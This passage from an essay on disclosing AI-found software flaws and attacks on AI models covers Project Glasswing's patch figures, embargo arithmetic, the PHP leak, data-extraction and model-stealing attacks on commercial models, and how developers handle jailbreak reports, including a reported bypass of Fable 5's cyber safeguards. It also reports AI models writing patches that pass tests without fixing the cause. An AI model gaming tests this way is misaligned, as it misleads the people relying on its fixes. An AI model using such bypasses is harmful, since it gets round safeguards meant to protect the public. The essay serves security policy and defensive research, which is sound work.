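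On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Vetted users could get the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

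Defenders therefore had exclusive access to this class of model for nine weeks after the announcement, and privileged access to its hacking abilities for longer. OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release by model size, whereas Anthropic staged its release by user and by task. Anthropic's approach is possible only when the developer runs the model on its own machines and can refuse requests, so an academic who publishes code can't use it.

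A developer also doesn't fully control such a scheme. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-June, and access returned only after about two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The developer's lead is also temporary. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The value of Project Glasswing therefore depends largely on how much software its participants could repair before then.

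### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws only for the open-source software it scans itself. It keeps a dashboard of totals and a ledger with one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report (Anthropic, 2026). A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the first count, from 22 May. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

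| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | Not stated | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | Not stated | 202 | 217 |

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. His November review for the company, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), divides the ledger's 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, which gives a rate of 0.6%. On the same basis, he found only 15 new fixes in two months and called the result "a staggering failure".

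That rate is too harsh. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no outside firm has checked, and maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 is also almost certainly too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the 217 are part of the dashboard's 629, which covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The ledger lists the project a flaw affects only when the flaw's disclosure period ends, which may be why it lags behind the dashboard. VulnCheck itself had counted 442 entries that it could attribute to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. After early September, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208.

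Even on the dashboard's figures, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say it was too early to judge, because developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, the first 1,596 reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that first batch, about 60% of it would still have been unpatched. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

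Some of the reports needed no patch. Six outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Nearly two thirds of all reports went to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Garrity had earlier found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

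The project seems to have worked much better for organisations that could use the model on their own software. In May, Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. The 629 does not include partners' repairs to their own products. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool, which used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said the difference was largely because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depended on volunteers. Some of those volunteers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

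Early access helps most when the people who receive it can also fix the flaws they find. Giving a stronger model to someone who only finds flaws mostly adds to a volunteer maintainer's workload. Anthropic has since responded to this problem with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

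Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Attackers with a similar model could therefore exploit a flaw once it is public, long before most people install the update.

These figures don't show how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders had used their head start well. The release of GPT-2 left the same ambiguity. Little misuse after a cautious release is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the caution was necessary.

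Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint. When it releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Until then, readers can't tell whether the flaw is real or serious. Academics could use the same technique to prove that they discovered an attack first, which would remove one reason for posting it online early.

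### When a conference requires the code

Researchers who want to withhold an attack may have to justify that decision to a conference. In 2025, USENIX began requiring authors to share their artefacts, and for its 2026 symposium it made them due on the day of submission so that reviewers could use them in judging the paper. Every paper needed an appendix titled "Open Science", listing what a reader would need to evaluate the work and where to find it. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper whose authors don't share their artefacts will be rejected immediately, even after conditional acceptance.

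That statement mentions no exceptions, but the 2026 call for papers let authors withhold artefacts because of licensing restrictions, to protect the people they had studied, or to prevent misuse of attack methods "before defenses are deployed". They had to explain the reason in the appendix. This requirement is sensible because many teams in Happe and Cito's audit withheld their code without citing safety.

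The exception for attacks suits the wolfSSL flaw much better than voice imitation, because it assumes that a defence is coming, after which the authors can release everything. If no defence is likely, authors could argue that the exception lasts indefinitely and a reviewer could reply that it was meant to be temporary, and the call gives no rule for settling the dispute.

The call is also unclear about whether authors could show attack code to reviewers and then restrict it. It made acceptance conditional on the "continued public availability" of any artefact provided at submission. Taken literally, this meant that anything submitted had to stay public, which gave authors with a dangerous tool a reason to show reviewers nothing. But the call also let authors explain why artefacts could not be available "during review or after publication", which suggests that reviewers might accept a restriction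 later. A clear option for confidential review would be better for both security and science, because reviewers could test a claim without its authors having to publish the attack code.

### Who gets past the gate

Gated access, in which only approved people receive the code or model, is a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. But it makes results harder to check, because researchers need the original attack to test a defence against it, and they need a paper's code to find its mistakes. USENIX invites papers that repeat earlier studies, but the original authors are the people best placed to refuse access, and they may not welcome a failed replication.

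Approving partners also takes work. OpenAI negotiated at length with each prospective GPT-2 partner and concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once and then giving them access to several models, as some genetics databases do. They also saw a conflict between fairness and security, because each additional partner increases the risk of a leak but a short list tends to favour well-connected institutions. They warned against letting private sharing unduly harm researchers with little computing power. A university with lawyers and a famous laboratory will usually find it easier to negotiate access than a student or a volunteer will.

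The selection of users for Mythos Preview showed how much power restricted release gives to whoever controls the list. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was vetting users of its own cyber models in a similar way. By October, Anthropic had moved to a three-tier application system. Under its published terms, organisations with developer or enterprise accounts can apply for any tier, while independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply as individuals for the first tier, Defense Access. This is much more open than the original list, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

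*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access, so that researchers need not fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. The same idea could work on a smaller scale for attack papers. USENIX already has a committee that checks artefacts. Such a committee could run restricted code in confidence, confirm that it does what the paper claims, and decide on later requests for access from other researchers. It would need secure machines and members with time to answer those requests for years after the conference.

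## Does telling the developer before publication work better?

Restricting access to an attack doesn't fix the flaw it exploits. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get the flaw fixed before most people hear of it. It works only if someone can fix the flaw and the flaw stays secret until they do. Even a company that runs its own AI model may be able to fix the flaw only partially.

### From the flaw to the paper

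Koch and colleagues compare coordinated disclosure with two alternatives. Under full disclosure, researchers publish the details at once, so the vendor has to act, but attackers can use the details until a fix arrives. Under private disclosure, researchers tell the vendor and never publish. Attackers learn nothing from them, but the vendor can ignore the report and leave the flaw for someone else to find. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix the flaw but sets a publication date, so the vendor can't delay forever.

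Before writing to the vendor, researchers make sure they can trigger the flaw reliably, and record the set-up and every step. This is harder with a language model than with most software, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. If a safeguard bypass works on one attempt in 20, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work and may dismiss the report as mistaken. A useful report therefore gives the model's version, the date, the settings and the number of attempts that succeeded.

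Next, the researchers work out whom to tell. Koch and colleagues list the product's developer, the supplier of a faulty component, the platform that distributes the product, and public authorities. In AI these are often different companies. A shop's chatbot may run on a model that one company trained and another hosts, and perhaps only one of the three can fix the flaw. Koch and colleagues cite earlier research that found it hard to identify and reach the people responsible for websites and blockchain programs. There can also be too many flaws to handle, and for this reason one team in their sample disclosed only the flaws it had confirmed.

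The researchers send the vendor a report, answer its questions and follow up if it doesn't reply. The vendor reproduces the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a fix before the paper comes out. In the 23 security papers that Koch and colleagues read, no team said it had done anything to ensure a fix beyond sending the report. The publication date is therefore often the only pressure researchers put on the vendor.

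### Does publicity make vendors faster?

The best-known evidence comes from software flaws of the early 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, with those of CERT/CC, a centre that passes researchers' reports to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

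Vendors were also slower to deal with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of each flaw. If so, whatever deadline researchers set, they might get a faster fix by going through an organisation that vendors already know.

These estimates measure the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is only a threat to publish. A vendor who believes the threat should hurry to fix the flaw before the deadline, but one who has seen researchers repeatedly extend deadlines may not. The flaws also were not randomly assigned to public or private disclosure. If researchers tend to report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fix serious flaws first, private disclosure will appear to speed up fixes more than it does.

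Arora and colleagues published a later version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), and shared their data, which cover 2001 to 2003. A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), used the data to check the result. After accounting for the flaw's severity, the year, the vendor's size and whether the software was open source, it concludes that patches took 35% longer on average under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised model. Without these adjustments, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately disclosed ones, which the post attributes to severity.

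The 35% figure seems to rest on a misreading. The model estimates the rate of patching, so a positive coefficient means faster patching, as it does for open-source software in the same model. The coefficient for private disclosure is also positive. With the post's own averaging, privately disclosed flaws were therefore patched at a 35% higher rate, which contradicts the conclusion. The effect also changes direction over time. For a flaw of average severity, the printed coefficients imply that private disclosure nearly tripled the rate of patching in 2001 but lowered it by about 30% in 2003.

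The post's author admits that the model fits poorly and describes the averaging as "hand waving", so the post doesn't refute Arora and colleagues, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of model. On balance, the evidence still suggests that publicity makes vendors patch faster, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is also more than 20 years old and comes from companies that shipped software to customers, many of whom then had to install each patch themselves.

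### An embargo in numbers

A simple calculation helps show when an embargo is worthwhile. Suppose a vendor needs 45 days to fix a flaw, whether or not it has been published, and other people rediscover the flaw at a rate of 5% a month and attack immediately. If the researchers publish at once, users are exposed for 45 days. If the researchers wait for the fix, users are exposed only if someone else finds the flaw first, and only for the days left until the fix.

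Chance of rediscovery = 1 − e^(−0.05 × 1.5) ≈ 7.2%

Expected exposure = 45 − (1 − e^(−0.075)) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.6 days

Here 1.5 is the length of the embargo in months, and 0.05 ÷ 30 is the daily rate of rediscovery. Under these assumptions, the embargo reduces expected exposure by about 96%, but other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumptions | Exposure if researchers publish at once | Expected exposure if they wait for a fix |
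|---|---|---|
| Fix takes 45 days either way; rediscovery at 5% a month | 45 days | 1.6 days |
| Publicity shortens the fix from 45 days to 16 | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Fix takes 16 days with publicity, 180 without | 16 days | 24 days |
| Fix takes 45 days either way; rediscovery at 50% a month | 45 days | 13 days |
| No fix exists | No end | No end once the attack is known; 45% chance of rediscovery within a year |

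The 16 days in the table come from subtracting Arora and colleagues' 29 days from the original 45. Even if publicity speeds up the fix by that much, immediate publication is far worse than an embargo if the vendor works steadily in private. To match the embargo, the vendor would have to produce a fix within two days of publication.

An embargo is risky when the vendor doesn't work steadily. If a vendor needs only 16 days to fix the flaw under public pressure, the embargo is better as long as the private repair takes less than about 144 days. Beyond that, the growing chance of rediscovery outweighs the benefit of secrecy. This is the main argument for a deadline, and it suggests that about three months leaves some margin.

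A deadline does not help users whose vendor ignores private reports and starts work only when the paper appears. With a 90-day embargo, those users face about six expected days of exposure before publication and 16 after it, which is more than if the researchers had published at once. But researchers seldom know in advance whether a vendor will act on a private report. If the vendors who do act finish in 45 days, the embargo reduces average exposure as long as they make up more than about 31% of vendors.

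The 5% rate of rediscovery is only an assumption, and it may now be too low because of AI tools. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes an exchange from a mailing list on open-source security. One participant was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so people should treat these flaws as already public. In May another participant objected that it was careless to make the reports public, but reasonable for developers to work on a fix in the open without giving sensitive details. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that the discussion had started from a maintainer's suspicion that other people's models would find the same flaws.

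Bachmeyer's conclusion holds only if the rate of rediscovery is very high. At 50% a month, ten times the original assumption, someone else would probably find the flaw during the 45 days, but the embargo would still reduce expected exposure from 45 days to 13. If publicity also shortened the repair to 16 days, the embargo's advantage would almost disappear. The case for immediate publication is therefore strongest when a flaw is easy to find with AI and the vendor can repair it much faster under pressure.

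Counting days treats every day of exposure as equally bad, which understates the benefit of an embargo. Publication informs every attacker who reads it, whereas rediscovery may inform only one person, who might be another honest researcher. But counting days also ignores that publication lets users protect themselves, for example by turning off the affected feature.

It also assumes that the danger ends when the vendor releases a fix. Koch and colleagues cite research by Arora and others in which patched flaws attracted more attacks than flaws that were kept secret or published without a patch. This makes sense because an attacker can study a patch to see what it repairs, then attack users who have not installed it. If users take another 30 days to install the patch, their exposure rises to 75 days with immediate publication and to about 32 with an embargo. A company that runs its own AI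 model avoids most of this delay because it can change the model for every user at once. Coordinated disclosure could therefore work better for a hosted model than for ordinary software, if the company can properly fix the flaw.

If a model's weights are public and no fix exists, an embargo has no obvious end date. It delays the danger, which may help if it gives users time to switch to another model or put a filter in front of the old one. After that, waiting longer achieves little. Researchers could warn users that the weakness exists and withhold the details, but if others have a 5% chance of finding them each month, there is a 45% chance that someone will do so within a year and a 50% chance within 14 months.

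### Two attacks on commercial models

Two well-known papers describe attacks on models that companies run themselves. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues report that they could get ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of each of two OpenAI models for less than $20.

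| | Nasr and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the developers | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Fix, and what the developers changed | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Publication | November 2023 | March 2024 |
| Commercial systems named | ChatGPT | Models from OpenAI, and Google's PaLM-2 |
| What the paper made public | The working prompt and a complete transcript | The method, results for the OpenAI models and possible defences |

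Nasr and colleagues published everything that even a reader with no technical skill needed to try the attack, so warning OpenAI was most useful before publication. Carlini and colleagues were more selective in their abstract. They give an internal dimension for each of the two models they attacked most fully, ada and babbage. They say they also recovered this dimension for gpt-3.5-turbo but do not give it, and they estimate that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

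The two flaws also differ in what a repair can achieve. OpenAI could block the prompt that Nasr and colleagues used, but the memorised text would still be in the model, where another prompt might reach it. With the attack by Carlini and colleagues, a company can change its service so that nobody else can copy the layer, but it can't take back a copy somebody already has. A warning before publication is especially valuable here, because even a fast repair afterwards may come too late.

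### Flaws that many models share

An attack developed on one company's model often works on others. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report no flaws at all, or tell only one developer and overlook the other companies affected. Telling one company can make matters worse for the rest, because the researchers may consider their duty done once that company repairs its model, and then publish a method that attackers can still use against other models.

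Telling every affected company also has drawbacks. Researchers have to either extend the embargo until the slowest company has finished or leave that company's users exposed. A leak also becomes more likely as more people know the secret. If each company had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 12 companies would be about 22%. The report may also show competitors how a company's safeguards fail, which could make that company reluctant to let researchers share details of its case.

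Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standard reports to every company concerned, much as CERT/CC does for software. Their proposal summarises a longer, 34-author paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which also recommends that developers set up programmes to coordinate the disclosure of flaws that carry over from one model to another. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, likewise argues that reporting of AI harms is too improvised and that machine learning needs its own process.

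A researcher who wants to warn a dozen companies about a flaw may currently have to write a dozen different reports, which helps explain why some warn only one. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a tool that produces a single report for all the relevant parties. It takes a person through eight steps, starting with three questions that classify the problem. Its creators compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they differed widely in what they covered, how many fields they had and whether people could report anonymously.

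A shared report would spare researchers from finding the right contact at each company, but the coordinator would still have to decide whether a company that fixes its model in a week must keep quiet until another finishes a fix that takes three months. Keeping quiet protects the slower company's users, but the faster company's fix can itself reveal the attack method, because anyone who compares the model's answers before and after it can see what changed.

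### Partial repairs

Coordinated disclosure relies on there being a point when the vendor has fixed the flaw and researchers can safely publish. That point is often hard to identify with AI models. *Securing AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that patches for machine learning systems often fix only part of the flaw, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Some vendors can't or won't patch at all. CSET therefore recommends that disclosures focus more on ways to limit the damage than on patches.

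Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic about safeguard bypasses. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, they write that companies can usually fix a bypass once they learn of it, and that the main obstacle is the lack of a safe and reliable way to tell them. The two accounts are compatible if a company can block the reported bypass while related ones still work.

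Test results fit this explanation. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measured how much less safe models became when someone tried to bypass their safeguards. All 39 models it tested were less safe under attack than in ordinary use. Some of the companies behind such models have been fixing individual bypasses for years, but evidently these fixes haven't made their safeguards hold under attack.

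When a software company fixes a flaw in its code, a paper about the flaw usually becomes harmless to people who have installed the update. When an AI company blocks one bypass, a paper on the method may still show readers how to look for others. An embargo that ends with the first fix can therefore be too short, but waiting until no variation works may delay publication indefinitely.

Researchers could reduce the problem by testing the fix before they publish, using variations that the company hasn't seen. They could report how many still work, so that the company learns whether it has blocked the method or only the example. If most variations still work after a reasonable extension, the researchers could describe the weakness and the defences in full but leave out the working prompts. Defenders would get less detail, but the company already has the private report.

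Incomplete repairs are also common in ordinary software, and relying on AI to write patches may make them more common. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to fix six serious software flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Few patches succeeded. The models often closed only some routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but a vendor who uses one to meet a deadline could still announce an incomplete fix.

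Some vendors do patch the flaws reported to them. In *Disclosures*, the AI security company Mindgard lists 156 flaws it has reported. Vendors accepted 132 and patched 98, which is 63% of those reported and 74% of those accepted. But the list includes flaws in the conventional software that runs AI models, which are much easier to patch than a model's behaviour, so the rate for safeguard bypasses could be lower.

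### The PHP leak

On 20 October 2026, the PHP project announced that it would release fixes for two critical flaws at 14:00 UTC the next day, according to *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (Helme, 2026). PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The announcement should have given website operators a day to prepare, but details of the flaws had already leaked.

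Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's security team, which found that someone had tried to exploit them on 17 October on one of its honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. On 21 October Amazon also found several proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate an attack, the earliest about 12 hours before the embargo was due to end. It recorded more attempts over the next six hours, but said it was unclear whether any of them would have worked against real systems. The methods varied enough to suggest several attackers. Amazon couldn't tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaws, so they may have been leaked or discovered independently.

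During those hours, the embargo hurt the people it was meant to protect. Attackers had information that most website operators lacked, and the PHP developers who could have explained the danger had promised to keep quiet. When someone suggested a temporary workaround, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that only an upgrade would help and added, "I sadly know too much." Outsiders used the public source code to work out unofficial protections, and some operators took their sites offline.

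The damage was smaller than many had feared. The security company Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts and found no public exploit that worked against any target, though some partners had privately shown it versions that worked on a variety of targets. Tsai reports another explanation, that the attack was unreliable on busy servers. It still succeeded in places, and on 25 October researchers at the company Dream found signs that attackers had taken over 25 servers by combining the PHP flaws with another one. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the response had been an overreaction.

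Even with the leak, the embargo probably reduced the time websites were exposed. The earliest known attempt came four days before the fixes, whereas immediate publication would have exposed websites for the whole time it took to write them. Researchers and vendors should still agree in advance what to do if a secret gets out. They could have a temporary protection ready and release it, with whatever fix exists, as soon as they see signs of an attack.

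Newer arrangements for sharing flaws may make leaks more likely. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, describes Athena, a scheme that the company Chainguard launched in June 2026. Members submit unpublished flaws in open-source software, many of them found through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI project, and choose how widely to share them and how long the embargo lasts. Members also receive repaired versions of the software, which should help large companies in the scheme, such as Cisco and JPMorganChase, protect themselves sooner. But more people could then leak a flaw before everyone else receives the repair.

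Keeping a bug secret among a few people has its own risk, as the PHP case also shows. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the bug long before the public did. At a rediscovery rate of 5% a month, somebody else has a 70% chance of finding a bug that is left unfixed for two years. A publication deadline in 2024 might also have led to a leak, but it would have given the maintainers a reason to fix the bug before attackers had today's AI tools to exploit it.

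## Will AI developers accept and act on reports?

PHP's maintainers at least agreed that the bug was theirs to fix, but a researcher who gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards may find that the company doesn't consider this a flaw or has no clear place to report it. A conference can require authors to warn the developer, but this does little good if nobody reads the warning.

### What companies agree to hear about

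In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 companies with substantial AI products handle reports from outsiders. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for valid reports, and 16% published rules for reporting but did not pay. The remaining 8% gave little more than an email address.

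Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Nearly half of all the companies accepted reports about their products but didn't say whether AI flaws counted. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel for reports. When companies mentioned AI flaws, whether they accepted a report depended heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
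|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data through an AI system | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Corrupting a model's training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions that make a model act against its operator's or user's wishes) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Safeguard bypass | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that could harm them or their customers, such as model theft or leaks of customer data. Bypassing a safeguard may instead harm someone who has never used the product, and most of the companies that mentioned bypasses did not want them reported.

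Google gave two reasons: a bypass only "impacts a user's own session", and preventing bypasses completely might be infeasible. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bounty because nobody can fix them directly. Other companies said that the behaviour was expected, that it had no measurable effect on security, or that they couldn't reproduce it reliably.

Google's point about sessions is correct about account security, because a user who bypasses the safeguards in a private chat gains no access to anyone else's account. But it doesn't address what the user might do with the answers. The argument that bypasses are unfixable is a fair reason not to promise money for each one, since a company could end up paying for endless variations. It is a weaker reason to refuse all reports, because a company that can't stop every bypass would still benefit from knowing which ones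 work.

Policies have changed quickly. In December 2018, Tripadvisor became the first company in the sample to mention AI, which it excluded. Seven companies changed their rules on AI flaws in 2023, at least 20 did in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025. Changes to what companies accept outnumbered changes to what they exclude by two to one. As recently as August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

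Companies don't always act as their written policies suggest. The maker of the code editor Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. But Piao and colleagues cite a team that reported a weakness to several providers of commercial language systems and got little response, and most did not fix it at the time.

### Complaints from people who report bypasses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their critique of the system in August 2026. Both look for bypasses, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They know the reporting channels better than most people, but they would also benefit from the open, paid programmes they recommend, so their complaints are worth comparing with what the companies say.

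Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. For bypasses that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies run bounties that researchers must apply to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone who isn't accepted, or won't sign the secrecy agreement, has nowhere to report such a bypass safely.

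In the May 2026 version of its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic excludes bypasses from the bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. It does not mention a secrecy agreement for people who use that address. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed reporting systems, including OpenAI's public form for reporting harmful content. They found that the form made no provision for coordinating with other organisations or for publishing the report.

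Researchers who report a safeguard bypass may still struggle to get a developer's attention. Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but the promise appears in a policy about flaws in its code and infrastructure, and it is unclear whether it covers a safeguard bypass reported by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

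Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes, according to the critique. But Piao and colleagues counted Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively encouraged reports of AI flaws, and Longpre and colleagues found that Google's programme defined four kinds of prompt attack and covered three of them. Google sent reports of prohibited content to other channels.

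Google says it leaves bypasses out because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user could label an answer unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it. They also received no acknowledgement. They dispute Google's reason, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples.

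Anthropic's experience supports both sides of that dispute. The US government imposed its export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by 30 June the company had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. So a determined company can block one bypass within three weeks. But the new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. Google is right that the general problem will take years, but companies can still accept reports and block particular techniques in the meantime.

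The most serious complaint concerns SpaceXAI, which asks people to send reports of model problems to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a bypass that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one email, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. But a researcher who receives only an automated reply can't tell whether publishing would be safe.

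Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent about reports for legal reasons. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the developer for negligence. However, ignoring a warning about chemical weapons would presumably hurt the developer in court too.

### Secrecy agreements without an end date

Some bounties require secrecy agreements that, unlike an embargo, have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms for its weapons bounty, under which participants may not tell outsiders about any bypass or vulnerability, "even resolved ones", unless the company expressly agrees. OpenAI's secrecy terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

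An academic can't easily accept such terms, because that would mean giving the company a veto over the paper before knowing what the research would find. The best-organised channels for reporting the most dangerous bypasses therefore suit people who are willing to be paid and keep quiet. When a conference tells authors to warn the developer, they need a channel that leaves them free to publish.

The agreements also make it harder to warn other companies whose models share the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may tell anyone beyond the first company. They want agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

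There is a good argument for keeping models' answers in the weapons programmes permanently secret, because instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous after a patch stops a model from giving them out. The prompts may need to stay secret too, since old ones might work on other models. Neither reason justifies hiding that a bypass existed or how long the company took to block it.

### Who decides how serious a bypass is

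Developers usually grade the bypasses people report to them, often by criteria they don't publish. They have an interest in low grades because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetable for fixing them.

Disagreement over severity can have large consequences, as the Fable 5 case shows. The US government thought the Amazon report serious enough to restrict a commercial product three days after its release. Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. This comparison is sensible, and others with access to the report could repeat it, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result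 because its product was off the market.

Partly in response, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
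- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little work and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

A bypass that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but the same bypass would rate 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

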